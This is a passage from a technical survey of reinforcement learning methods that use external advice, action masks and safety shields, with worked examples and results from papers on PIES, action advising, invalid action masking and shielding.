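In the repaired version, the agent keeps the learned potential but chooses the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φₜ(s, a). In the small grid, this agent reached the optimal policy despite the bad advice. But when Behboudian and colleagues reversed the advice so that it rewarded steps toward the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice.

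The reason becomes clear from how the total W = Q + Φ changes when the agent takes action a in state s:

change in W(s, a) = η[r + γW(s′, a′) − W(s, a)] + change in Φ(s, a)

The part with η is the update an ordinary Sarsa learner would make without advice. The advice affects only the change in Φ, which is negative for an advised action because Φ is learning to predict minus the bonus. In the runs with good advice, Φ had a learning rate of 0.1. The first time the agent takes an advised step, Φ for that step drops from 0 to −0.1, the shaping reward is still 0, and the total falls to −0.1, so the advised action now looks worse than those the agent hasn't tried.

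This continues until Φ settles. *Policy invariant explicit shaping* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2021), an extended version of the work, lists the potentials during training. For one advised move, the potential was −0.09 after 10 episodes, −0.56 after 30 and −0.97 after 60. The agent began to find the optimal policy after about episode 50, when the potentials had nearly stopped changing. A fixed action potential avoids the problem because the designer sets it at the start, so the agent's first choices already favour the advice, whereas a potential that starts at zero and is then fully corrected does not steer the agent this way.

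### Biasing the choice and fading the bias

Behboudian and colleagues replaced the method with one they call policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES). The agent learns its Q-values from the task reward alone. It learns a separate table Φ, this time predicting the discounted sum of the adviser's bonuses with a plus sign, and uses it only when choosing:

choose the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ξΦ(s, a)

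The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. The advice therefore has no weight from the sixth episode onward when C = 5, and from the fifty-first when C = 50.

Knox and Stone had earlier biased action choices in a similar way, using a model of a human trainer's immediate approval. PIES instead adds up the approval expected in future, so an action can score well because it leads to states where the agent will earn more approval. Advice can therefore affect choices many steps earlier, but an adviser who only gives rewards can also make going back and forth attractive until ξ has fallen far enough.

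The guarantee is sound because, once ξ is zero, the agent is an ordinary Sarsa learner, which converges under the usual conditions even if it starts with poor Q-values. The same argument would apply to any influence on the agent's choices, however harmful, as long as that influence ends. The argument does not limit how much the agent loses before then.

The fade constant C largely determines that loss. Suppose the agent already has the correct Q-values for the middle square of the corridor, where moving down is worth 0.171 more than moving up, but its learned advice table rates moving up higher by 1. The agent moves up while ξ exceeds 0.171, which lasts 5 episodes with C = 5 and 42 with C = 50. A longer fade is better when the advice is good, since a short one may remove the advice before the agent has learned enough to do without it.

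In the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues tried constants of 5, 10, 20 and 50 and kept the one with the best learning curve for each adviser, which was 5 for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one. Their 2020 comparison used those values. They also chose the learning rates separately. PIES found the optimal policy with bad advice and learned faster with good advice. But each curve came from settings suited to the quality of the advice, and a designer who knew which constant to use would already know whether to follow the adviser.

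The 2021 version partly answers this objection by showing results for all four constants. With bad advice and C = 50, the agent still reached the optimal policy soon after the bias had gone. With good advice, the constant made almost no difference. In this grid, a designer who knows nothing about the adviser could therefore choose C = 5 and lose very little. But good advice could help only a little there anyway, since an agent without it also learns in a few episodes.

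The best constants were also larger in the larger tasks, where advice helped more (100 for the 20-by-20 grid and 200 for the cart-pole). Behboudian and colleagues tested only good advice in those tasks, so the results don't show how much an agent would lose by following bad advice for 100 or 200 episodes in a task where it rarely finds the goal by itself.

### Letting returns decide how long to listen

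Satsangi and Behboudian (2023), in *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that a good fade schedule requires knowing the quality of the advice in advance. They let the agent learn this during training by treating the choice between its own Q-values and the advice table as a two-armed bandit. The agent chooses which to act on before each episode and uses the episode's task return to evaluate that choice.

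An ordinary bandit method has trouble because one arm is still learning. Satsangi and Behboudian show this in a 20-by-20 grid where each step gives a reward of −0.1, the goal gives 100 and an episode stops after 2,000 steps. One of their advisers always recommends moving east, toward an exit in another corner that gives only 5. An agent that takes this exit after 20 steps gets a return of 3, while one that goes straight to the goal gets about 96. But an untrained agent can expect to wander until the time limit and get −200, so the advice looks excellent at first.

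Averages over past returns then change slowly. Suppose the agent's own policy times out 20 times before it learns the way to the goal. It then needs 44 successes to raise its average return above 3. If the bandit picks the arm with the higher average except for a random choice in one episode out of ten, it uses the agent's own policy in about one episode out of 20, so running that policy 64 times takes about 1,300 episodes. In the experiment, an ε-greedy bandit of this kind stayed with the bad exit.

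Satsangi and Behboudian propose three remedies. The simplest, Lazy PIES, picks each arm half the time until the average return from the advice falls below the agent's own, then drops the advice for good. In the example above, it would drop the advice after about 130 episodes instead of 1,300. The other two, UCB-PIES and Racing PIES, assume that returns never get worse with practice, and forecast each arm's returns by extending a curve fitted to its past returns. UCB-PIES picks the arm with the highest optimistic forecast. Racing PIES picks between the arms at random until the forecast for the advice is clearly below what the agent's own policy has already achieved.

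When the adviser recommended the poor exit, UCB-PIES found the real goal almost as quickly as an agent without advice. Racing PIES also found it but took longer. An adversarial adviser who recommended only west and north slightly distracted both, while Lazy PIES dropped that adviser from the start. With good advice, all three learned faster than the unadvised agent.

The forecasts also assume that using one arm has no effect on the other. This conflicts with the purpose of advice, since the agent is supposed to learn from the episodes in which it follows the adviser. The conflict did no visible harm in these grids. A more practical limit is that the agent accepts or rejects an adviser for a whole episode at a time. An adviser who is wrong in only one hallway will lose every episode that passes through it, and the agent will reject the good advice along with the bad.

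### Following a teacher's actions

The agent can also do what a teacher recommends and learn from the result. Neither the reward nor the Q-values need any adjustment, because Q-learning can learn from actions that someone else chose. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2021) describes action advising as a setting in which a student agent may ask a teacher for an action a limited number of times. Because the teacher's attention is limited, most work in this area is about when to ask. Using all the requests at the beginning works well in practice when only a few are allowed.

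Bad advice then does harm by depriving the agent of experience. Suppose a teacher tells the household robot to go left at a junction where it should go right. If the robot always obeys, it never tries going right while the advice lasts, so its Q-value for that move can't improve. If it obeys only half the time, it can try going right on the other visits. Random mistakes are less serious than a consistent one like this. A teacher who makes random mistakes 10 percent of the time will get 20 decisions in a row right only 12 percent of the time, but will still recommend the correct action on most visits to any one place.

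İlhan and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the advice already received, so that the student could reuse it without using more of the budget. The student follows the network's recommendation when the network is sufficiently certain. They measure certainty by switching off random parts of the network several times and checking how much its output varies. The method improved learning significantly in three Atari games with a competent teacher. With a bad teacher, the student would also repeat the teacher's mistakes in similar states. The certainty measure would not detect these mistakes, because it reflects whether the network has seen a similar state before, not whether the teacher was right.

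### Weighting advice by reliability

If the designer can estimate how often an adviser is right, the agent can weight the advice accordingly. Griffith and colleagues took this approach in 2013 with policy shaping, which treats a person's feedback as evidence about which action is best and combines it with the agent's own policy.

The weight follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose an adviser judges each action as right or wrong, is correct with probability ρ, and makes independent mistakes. If an action starts with even odds and has received n more approvals than disapprovals, the probability that it is right is

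ρⁿ / (ρⁿ + (1 − ρ)ⁿ)

If the adviser's feedback is correct with probability ρ = 0.8, one approval gives a probability of 0.8 that the action is good, and three approvals give 0.98. With ρ = 0.6, three approvals give only 0.77. At ρ = 0.5 the feedback has no effect, and below that the agent should do the opposite of what the adviser recommends.

A designer who overrates the adviser loses most of this protection. If ρ is 0.6 but the designer enters 0.9, three approvals produce a probability of 0.999 instead of 0.77. Assuming the adviser's answers are independent can cause the same error even when ρ is correct. A language model that misunderstands a task may give the same wrong recommendation every time, so three identical answers may provide little more evidence than one.

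### An experiment with uncertain human guidance

In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, Dagenais and David (2025) applied weighted advice to a software engineering problem. Engineers describe systems in formal models and change these models with small automated edits, called model transformations. A useful change can require a long sequence of edits, which the agent must find.

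Dagenais and David's test case was a simulated vehicle crossing a frozen lake of 12 by 12 tiles, where each move is a transformation. A fifth of the tiles are holes. Falling into one ends the episode with no reward, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. Before training starts, the adviser rates some tiles on a scale from −2 to +2, and each rating changes the probability of the moves that lead to that tile. The agent then trains for 10,000 episodes, so the highest possible total reward is 10,000. Dagenais and David tuned the learning settings in favour of the unadvised agent and averaged the results over 30 runs.

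They set the adviser's uncertainty u to a value between 0 and 0.8. The remaining weight, 1 − u, is divided between belief b that the tile is good and disbelief d. A rating of +2 puts it all on belief, and a rating of −2 puts it all on disbelief. Their formula for merging the rating with the agent's own probability p for a move simplifies to

new p = p(b + u) / [p(b + u) + (1 − p)(d + u)]

after which the program rescales the probabilities of all the moves so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule again. A rating of +2 divides the odds against the move by 1/u, which is the right adjustment for an adviser who is correct with probability 1/(1 + u). An uncertainty of 0.2 therefore corresponds to a reliability of 83 percent, and 0.8 to 56 percent.

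The ratings came from the oracle, a program with complete knowledge of the map, or from one of the two researchers, who also knew the whole map. The table shows the average total reward.

| Uncertainty u | Oracle, all tiles | Oracle, holes and goal | Person, 10% of tiles | Person, 5% of tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 9,915 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 9,686 | 8,949 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 7,974 | 5,216 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
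| 0.6 | 5,094 | 2,178 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,503 | 524 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

The agent without advice averaged 698. Every kind of advice produced a statistically significant improvement at uncertainties up to 0.4. At 0.6 and above, the differences were no longer significant, although most averages were still well above 698, so results must have varied widely between runs.

Dagenais and David conclude that human guidance helps even when it is uncertain. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the advisers knew where the holes were at every setting of u. A higher u made the agent trust this well-informed advice less, which is why the totals fell. An adviser who is actually unsure will sometimes rate a safe tile as a hole, and the experiment didn't include such mistakes.

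The formula gives a rough estimate of the harm wrong ratings would do. Suppose the only way to the goal leads over three tiles in a row that the adviser has wrongly rated −2, and the agent starts with a probability of 0.25 for each of its four moves. With u = 0.8, the probability of each necessary move falls to 0.22, and the agent makes all three about two thirds as often as it would without advice. The harm is greatest with u = 0.2, the setting that gained most from correct ratings. The probability then falls to 0.077, and the agent makes all three moves about 1/34 as often as it would without advice.

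With u = 0, a rating of −2 reduces the probability of moving onto the rated tile to exactly zero. The holes-and-goal oracle earned the highest total in the table at this setting, because its agent never had to learn about a hole by falling in. If a −2 rating were wrong, the agent would never step on the tile and so could not discover the mistake.

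## Forbidding actions by rule, and what a wrong rule costs

On Dagenais and David's frozen lake, an adviser with no uncertainty could rule out a move completely. Designers can use an action mask to do the same in almost any learner. Most masks remove moves that are impossible anyway. The video game Dota 2, for example, has 1,837,080 actions, and one picked at random will usually be invalid. Such a mask is harmless if the programmer writes it correctly. A mask based on the designer's opinion of which actions are bad is riskier, because it may wrongly forbid good ones.

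### What a mask does to the learner

A policy network gives each action a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. An action mask replaces the score of each forbidden action with a huge negative number before this step. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give an example with four actions that all have a score of 1, so each has a probability of 0.25. Masking the third action reduces its probability to practically zero and raises each of the others to 0.33.

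The mask also changes what the agent learns. Suppose the agent takes the first action and gets a return of 1. Without the mask, the update pushes the four scores in the direction (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). With the mask, the direction is (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33), so the update doesn't push the forbidden action's score. Huang and Ontañón prove that this is the correct update for the masked policy the agent follows.

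*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) explains that in Q-learning the mask has to apply in two places. The agent must choose only among allowed actions, even when it explores, and the maximum in the update must cover only the actions allowed in the next state. Without the second restriction, the update can use the value of an action the agent can never take. If the forbidden action starts with a Q-value of 1 and the best allowed action is worth 0.2, then with γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, the update pulls the preceding action's value toward 0.9 instead of 0.18. The agent never takes the forbidden action, so experience can't lower its Q-value.

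Even a correctly programmed mask prevents the agent from trying a forbidden action and finding out that the rule is wrong, as with the wrongly rated tile on the frozen lake. If Q-values are stored in a table, the action's value stays at its initial value. In a neural network, updates for other actions may shift it, but they carry no information about what the forbidden action would have achieved. Even if the Q-value rose, the mask would block the action until someone changed the rule.

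### Two routes to the dishwasher

Suppose a household robot can reach the dishwasher by a three-step route or a six-step route, and the last step of each route gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the short route is worth 0.9² = 0.81 and the long one 0.9⁵ = 0.59. The designer wrongly believes that the short route is bad and can build this belief into the learner in several ways.

| How the designer uses the belief | Route after full training | Loss per run |
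|---|---|---|
| Mask on the short route | Long | 0.22 |
| Penalty of 0.1 for entering the short route | Short | 0 |
| Penalty of 0.3 for entering the short route | Long | 0.22 |
| Potential of −1 on the first square of the short route | Short | 0 |
| Heuristic of 0 along the short route, λ = 0.8 | Long | 0.22 |
| The same heuristic, λ = 0.9 | Short | 0 |
| Advice against the short route that fades to zero | Short | 0 |

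A penalty on the first step changes the robot's choice once the penalty exceeds 0.22. If it comes on the third step instead, discounting shrinks it and the threshold rises to 0.27. *VAM* (2026), which restricts the moves a language model may play in chess, describes a mask as the limiting case of an infinite penalty. The optimal policy is then the same as under a hard mask, but an agent that learns from penalties still attempts the forbidden moves during training.

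The potential gives a shaping reward of −0.9 for entering the short route, but the next step cancels it. In the heuristic-guided method, if the guesses for the long route are correct, the short route appears to be worth 0.81λ², so the robot prefers that route once λ exceeds about 0.85.

The zeros in the table leave out losses from delay. If a wrong potential keeps the robot on the long route for 500 runs, the robot loses about 110. With a mask, it loses the same amount over those 500 runs and continues to lose 0.22 on every later run, for a total of about 2,200 over 10,000 runs. If the long route didn't exist, the robot would lose 0.81 per run under the mask, because it could not deliver the cup at all.

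Now suppose the warning is true, and the short route leads to an accident on 20 percent of trips. A robot with soft guidance can learn this from experience only by having accidents. The first one happens on the fifth trip on average, and there is an 11 percent chance that the first ten trips all go well and the robot learns that the route is good. Even after it has learned to avoid the route, a robot that explores with ε = 0.1 still takes it on one run in 20 and has an accident on one run in 100. Krasowski and colleagues note that methods that only build safety into the learning objective can be unsafe during training, especially at the start.

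Potentials and fading advice also can't protect anything that the task reward leaves out. If accidents scratch the furniture but the robot is rewarded only for delivering cups, the short route remains optimal and the robot will eventually settle on it. The designer has to penalize the damage in the reward or forbid the route.

### When to forbid

Let p be the chance that the rule is wrong. If it is wrong, forbidding the action costs C_false more than soft guidance would. If it is right, soft guidance costs C_harm more than forbidding the action. Both costs cover the whole time the rule stays in force. Forbidding is better on average when p × C_false is less than (1 − p) × C_harm, or

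p < C_harm / (C_harm + C_false)

For 10,000 runs, C_false is the permanent loss minus the loss from delay, or about 2,195 − 110 = 2,085. Suppose that, if the warning is true, a softly guided robot takes the short route 100 times, and each accident carries a penalty of 50. Then C_harm is 100 × (0.2 × 50 − 0.22) = 978, where 0.22 is the benefit of arriving sooner. The designer should forbid the route if the chance that the rule is wrong is below 978/(978 + 2,085), or 32 percent.

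| Cost of one accident | Forbid if p is below (10,000 runs) | Forbid if p is below (100,000 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 32% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 83% | 31% |

The right-hand column assumes that the robot still takes the short route only 100 times. The thresholds there are lower because a false prohibition does harm on every run, while soft guidance does most of its harm during learning. A designer who intends to leave a rule in place for years therefore needs to be surer of it than one who will review it next month. The formula also treats one accident with a cost of 500 as no worse than ten with a cost of 50 each. If a single accident would be unacceptable, the designer should give it a higher cost.

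### Three industrial problems

Stappert and colleagues used PPO to test masks on a paint shop, an electricity contract and a warehouse. The designer's knowledge ranged from proved facts to a rule of thumb that was wrong in some settings.

In the paint shop, cars arrive in a random order of colours, and each colour change uses time and paint. The agent can store cars in a buffer whose lanes work as queues, and retrieve them in a different order. One mask removed impossible moves. Another made the agent retrieve a car of the current colour whenever one was at the front of a lane. A third made it store a car of the current colour in an empty lane, ready for immediate retrieval, and a fourth made it store cars behind others of the same colour. The fourth rule was unproven, so it applied only when the second and third forbade nothing.

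Stappert and colleagues used ten sequences of 100 cars for each buffer size. With eight lanes of eight places, the agent with all four masks needed about half as many colour changes as the agent with none. With two lanes of two places, the masks made almost no difference. In a medium-sized problem, the unmasked agent took 500,000 steps to reach positive rewards, while an agent whose only mask blocked impossible moves had them from the first episode.

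The second rule is safe to enforce. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (*Solving the Paint Shop Problem with Flexible Management of Multi-Lane Buffers*, 2025) proved that retrieving a car of the current colour is always optimal, so a mask that enforces the rule leaves at least one optimal solution available. They trained agents with this mask and the one on impossible moves, then tested them on 170 problems. The agents beat existing methods on most, but did slightly worse on the smallest buffers with 15 colours and the largest with 10 or 15. A wrong rule can't explain the weaker results, so the agents must have failed to learn the optimal solutions still available to them.

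In the electricity problem, a company has to keep its load below 1.24 all day to avoid a large payment. The agent decides every 15 minutes whether to turn off the air conditioning, which it may do only three times a day. It sees a forecast of the next period's load and gets a reward of 1 or −1 at the end of the day. The mask forbids turning off the air conditioning unless the forecast reaches a threshold. After a million training steps, the agents succeeded on the following shares of 100 test days.

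| Standard deviation of forecast error | No mask, or threshold of 0.2 to 0.6 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 1.0 | Threshold 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 46% | 74% | 85% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 23% | 31% | 61% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 17% | 23% | 48% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 34% |

The unmasked agent failed even with perfect forecasts, although it could have followed the same policy as the masked agents that succeeded every time. An untrained agent that turns off the air conditioning half the time uses up its three chances within six periods on average, or an hour and a half, so it almost never has one left for the peak and rarely, if ever, receives a reward of 1.

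The best mask also made mistakes. Suppose the load is about to reach 1.30 and the forecast error has a standard deviation of 0.2. About 31 percent of the time, the forecast then falls below 1.2 and the mask wrongly forbids the agent from turning off the air conditioning. Agents trained with this mask still succeeded on 61 percent of days, compared with none for agents without it.

In the warehouse, the agent orders between 0 and 100 items at a time, in multiples of ten. Average demand is 5 items per period, and keeping an item in stock costs 1 per period. Deliveries take either exactly four periods or a random number from one to eight. The masks came from the base-stock rule, which is to order enough to bring the items in stock and on order up to a fixed level. One mask allowed orders within 10 items of that amount, and the other allowed any order at least that large. The table gives the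 average cost per period.

| Cost of a lost sale | Delivery time | No mask | Order close to the rule | Order at least as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | 2.112 | 2.186 | 2.198 |
| 1 | Random | 3.266 | 3.560 | 3.791 |
| 4 | Fixed | 5.330 | 5.058 | 5.155 |
| 4 | Random | 8.311 | 7.933 | 8.105 |

When a lost sale cost only 1, the masks raised costs by 4 to 16 percent. At that penalty, holding an item in stock for more than one period costs more than losing the sale, so running short can be cheaper. With a target level of 18 and 5 items in stock or on order, the rule gives an order of 13. The first mask allows only 10 or 20 and the second requires at least 20, so the agent can't postpone ordering under either one.

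When a lost sale cost 4, the same kinds of mask lowered costs by 2 to 5 percent. The base-stock rule fits this case better because it becomes optimal as lost sales become very expensive. The unmasked agent could have followed any policy open to the masked ones, so its higher cost must come from incomplete learning. A designer who uses the formula for p should therefore also count slower learning as a disadvantage of not forbidding actions.

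Stappert and colleagues apparently trained only one agent per setting, so the smaller differences could be luck. But at each cost of a lost sale, all four differences from the unmasked agent were in the same direction.

### How unmasked agents lose good actions

When some actions are impossible, the usual alternative to masking them is to penalize the agent for trying them. Huang and Ontañón compared the two methods in a simplified strategy game where a worker collects resources. On the largest map, only 2 of the 576 squares usually held a unit that the agent could command. Agents with a mask scored 40 points on maps of every size and got there within the first 9 to 18 percent of training. Agents with penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 averaged at most 1 point on the three larger maps. On the smallest map, a penalty of 0.01 also led to 40 points, but a penalty of 1 discouraged exploration so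 much that the agents scored nothing.

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain part of this failure. In the game Craftax, the action "descend" works only on a staircase. Early in training, the agent tries it in many places without one, and each useless attempt lowers the network's score for "descend". The network uses many of the same features for places with and without staircases, so the score also falls for staircases the agent hasn't reached yet.

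They prove that, under certain conditions, the probability of the action on its first staircase is at most e^(−K)/n, where n is the number of actions and K is the sum, over all downward pushes, of the part that carries over to the staircase. Craftax has 43 actions, so the probability starts at about 2.3 percent, and a K of 5.4 reduces it to 0.01 percent or less. In their experiment, the probability fell below 0.01 percent within 50 million frames and stayed below 1 percent for more than 100 million. With a mask, it stayed between about 50 and 100 percent.

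For the strongest network, the damage was mostly delay, and it ended with a return of 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one. The gap was larger for the simplest network, which ended with 26.9 without a mask and 30.4 with one. A designer's own penalties could also discourage the agent from taking an action in places where it is needed.

### Removing a mask after training

A list of valid actions is usually available in a simulator but often isn't on a real machine, so the designer may have to train with a mask and operate without it. Training never directly lowers a masked action's score, so the agent may favor that action once the mask is removed.

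When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask from trained agents, the average score fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to about 17 on the two largest. These agents still did much better than those trained with penalties, except on the smallest map, where agents trained with a penalty of 0.01 scored 40. Removing the mask did far more damage in the experiments by Zabounidis and colleagues. Returns on Craftax, which had been between 30 and 46, fell to −0.9 for all three kinds of network. In a simpler task with doors, returns fell from about 1 to between 0.1 and 0.3.

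Kristensen and Burelli (2020), in *Strategies for Using Proximal Policy Optimization in Mobile Puzzle Games*, report that a mask failed after about 1.5 million training steps. The network put all its probability on an invalid move, and the mask removed that move, leaving the program with no action to choose. Without the mask, this agent picked valid moves less often than a random player.

Giving the agent the list of valid moves as an extra input, while leaving every move available, worked better. This agent needed 0.5 million steps to reach the same level that an agent without the list reached in 4 million, and it completed more levels than any other version. The list sometimes marked invalid moves as valid, but this caused no visible trouble. Wrongly marking a valid move as invalid should also do less harm than forbidding it, because the agent can still try the move and learn that the list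 was wrong.

Zabounidis and colleagues kept the mask during training but also trained the network to predict which actions were valid. When they removed the mask, they used these predictions in its place. The best network then scored 43.2 on Craftax, close to the 43.9 of an agent that had never had a mask. Its training gave more weight to prediction errors that would change the agent's behaviour. With a standard weighting, the score was only 21.2.

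A predicted mask can also forbid valid actions, and overall accuracy is a poor measure of these errors. If "descend" is valid in one of 200 states, a predictor that always marks it invalid is right 99.5 percent of the time for that action, but the agent can never leave the first floor. Zabounidis and colleagues recommend first checking accuracy on actions that are rarely valid.

Adding a mask after training can also fail. Stappert and colleagues suggest it as a way for managers to correct a trained policy without retraining. This works if the mask blocks the first step of the robot's short route and the robot has also learned the long one. If the mask blocks only the third step, the robot's learned value for entering the short route is still 0.81, so it walks two steps and gets stuck.

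### Letting the agent learn the mask

Designers often know a rule but can't program the agent to recognize when it applies. In Sudoku, a digit may not appear twice in a row or column, but an agent that sees only a picture of the board has to read the digits before it can use this rule. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to read the board while the agent learns to play. The only feedback the network gets is whether each move broke a rule. The program finds the most likely description of the board consistent with the rules, then masks every move the rules would forbid on that board.

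On five-by-five boards with handwritten digits, this agent broke a rule in 2.5 percent of episodes by the end of training and earned an average reward of 0.8, while plain PPO broke a rule in every episode and earned −2.2. The learned mask gave less protection early on, when the network couldn't yet read the board, so this approach suits tasks where early mistakes do little harm. Han and colleagues also showed that one illegal move could teach the agent to avoid three related ones. If the designer's rule were wrong, this could spread the error to other moves. Han and colleagues assume the rules are correct and leave incorrect ones to future work.

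If nobody knows the rule, the agent can try actions and record which ones fail. In *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) calculate how much reward the agent loses when each invalid attempt ends the run. They assume that d unknown numbers determine which actions are valid, and that each attempt reveals an exact score calculated from them. A learner that never repeats an avoidable mistake makes at most d of them. If a run has H steps worth at most 1 each, the learner loses at most dH in total. They also construct tasks where no learner can guarantee a loss below H(d − 1)/4, given enough runs. With H = 20 and d = 11, these limits are 220 and 50.

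The agent can lose less reward by choosing where to experiment. In one example from Reboul and colleagues, failing on the first step loses the whole run's reward of H. A safe but slightly worse route lets the agent test equivalent actions on the last step, where a failure loses only about 2. An optimistic learner never takes that route because it assumes each untried action at the start will lead straight to the best outcome. Reboul and colleagues therefore propose a learner that plans its experiments.

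Their analysis depends on exact feedback, which makes one attempt enough to show whether an action is valid. On the robot's short route, however, four trips out of five go well, so one safe trip is weak evidence about whether the designer's warning was right.

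## Building a shield from a model that may be wrong

When an action goes wrong only some of the time, as on the robot's short route, the designer has to decide how much risk is acceptable and then work out which actions exceed it. A designer who writes a mask by hand does both by judgement. With a shield, the designer sets the limit and a program calculates the risk of each action from a model of the environment. The calculation can cover many steps into the future, so a shield can block an action long before the danger becomes visible. But the calculation depends on the model, and a mistake in the model can make the shield allow actions that exceed the limit or block actions that don't.

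### From a safety requirement to a set of allowed actions

The designer starts with a safety requirement, which lists what must never happen. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 flow out. To limit wear, the controller must also keep each valve setting for at least three seconds. A program translates a rule like this into an automaton, here little more than a counter of seconds, and adds the automaton's state to the model.

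The model only has to cover what matters for safety, which here is the water level, the valve and the counter. The agent's task is to save energy, but the designer can build the shield without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the level.

The program then works backward from the states that break the requirement. It marks them as dangerous, adds every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The shield allows an action only if none of its possible outcomes is a marked state. It allows opening the valve at 93 litres but forbids it at 94, because three seconds of the fastest inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres and fill the tank.

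This method treats an unlikely accident like a likely one, which can leave the agent with very little it may do. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, also describe a version that uses probabilities. Let Dₖ(s, a) be the probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps if the agent takes action a in state s and the safest available action from then on. The program calculates it one step at a time:

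Dₖ(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Dₖ₋₁(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, P is the model's probability of reaching each one, and the minimum covers the actions a′ available there. An unsafe state counts as 1, and a safe state counts as 0 once no steps remain. The shield allows an action if the result does not exceed the risk limit.

Suppose the household robot passes the stairs safely 90 percent of the time and slides onto a wet landing the other 10 percent. On the landing, braking leads to a fall 30 percent of the time and turning leads to one 60 percent of the time. If the robot brakes whenever it slides, the risk of passing the stairs is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 percent, so a shield with a limit of 10 percent allows it. Once the robot is on the landing, both actions exceed the limit. The designer therefore has to program a fallback, such as taking the safest available action,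 which here is braking.

The shield can block unsafe actions before the agent chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Blocking works like an action mask and leaves the final choice to the agent. Replacement is easier to add to existing software, but the agent must then credit the outcome to the action the robot actually took. If the agent chooses to roll forward and the shield makes the robot brake, recording the outcome under "roll forward" will teach the agent that rolling forward is safe.

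Limiting the risk of each decision does not limit the total risk. Könighofer and colleagues describe a task in which the chance of an accident within four steps must stay below 10 percent, and a single use of one risky action reaches that limit. The shield still permits the action at every step, because the agent could always act safely afterwards. If each use carries a 10 percent risk, an agent that takes the action four times has an accident with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent.

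### What the guarantee covers

Alshiekh and colleagues guarantee that a shielded agent satisfies the safety requirement from the first step of training, however slowly it learns. Their shield forbids only actions that could endanger safety, so it interferes as little as possible.

The guarantee depends on a conservative model, which must include everything that can happen in the real environment but may also include events that never occur. Könighofer and colleagues stress that if the model wrongly treats a state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it. A shield also can't correct a camera that misidentifies an obstacle.

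They test shields on a simulated delivery drone. In one test, the shield's model assumed that a second drone was trying to cause a collision. The shielded agent never collided during training, and it learned to deliver packages in a fraction of the time an unshielded agent needed. In the other test, wind pushed the drone off course with a probability of 5 percent. Shields that accepted a 3 or 5 percent risk over the next 20 steps led to faster learning and higher rewards than no shield. These shields also beat one that accepted no risk, which sent the drone round a building. In both tests the shield had a suitable model, so the results show what shielding can achieve when the designer's knowledge is sound.

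### How errors in the model reach the agent

In the tank, a wrong figure for the fastest inflow is enough to cause very different failures.

| Fastest inflow in the model (litres per second) | True fastest inflow | Effect on the shield |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | Missed hazard: it allows opening the valve at 93 litres, and the tank can overflow |
| 5 | 2 | False prohibition: it forbids opening the valve from 85 litres up, although this is safe below 94 |
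| 40 | 2 | No permitted action: opening the valve could overflow even a nearly empty tank, and keeping it closed could drain the tank |

In the last case the program can't produce a shield. Könighofer and colleagues suggest lowering the safety requirement, if possible, when no safe action exists. That would be the wrong remedy here, because the requirement can be met and the error is in the model.

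When a shield limits the estimated probability of an accident, a model error matters if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the limit. Suppose the limit is 10 percent, the model puts the risk of an action at 5 percent, and the true risk is 15 percent. The shield allows the action, and over 100 uses the robot has about 15 accidents, although the designer expected 5 and would have accepted 10. If the model instead estimates 15 percent and the true risk is 5 percent, the shield forbids an acceptable action and, as with a wrong mask, the agent can't discover the mistake.

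Small errors in the model also accumulate over the steps the shield looks ahead. If the model gives an accident risk of 0.5 percent per step, the risk over 20 steps is 9.5 percent, just under the limit. But if the true risk is 1.5 percent per step, the risk over 20 steps is 26 percent.

### Estimating the risk from trials

A designer who doesn't know the probabilities can estimate them from trials, but the observed frequency alone is not a safe basis for a shield. If the true risk of a slip is 15 percent, 20 trials will produce one slip or none about 18 percent of the time, and the designer would then estimate the risk at 5 percent or less.

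A more cautious designer calculates a range of plausible risks and compares its upper end with the limit. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple range. After n trials, the true risk lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the observed frequency with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05. Five slips in 100 trials then give an upper bound of about 19 percent, so the shield should block the action. Fifty slips in 1,000 trials give the same frequency but an upper bound of about 9 percent, so the shield can allow it. At a frequency of 5 percent, the upper bound drops below 10 percent after about 740 trials.

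The model of a whole environment contains many such estimates, and a guarantee for the shield requires all of them to hold at once. With 1,000 estimates, a simple way to limit the overall chance of error to at most 5 percent is to allow each one a 0.005 percent chance of error.

| Slips and trials | Number of estimates that must all hold | Upper bound | Decision at a 10% limit |
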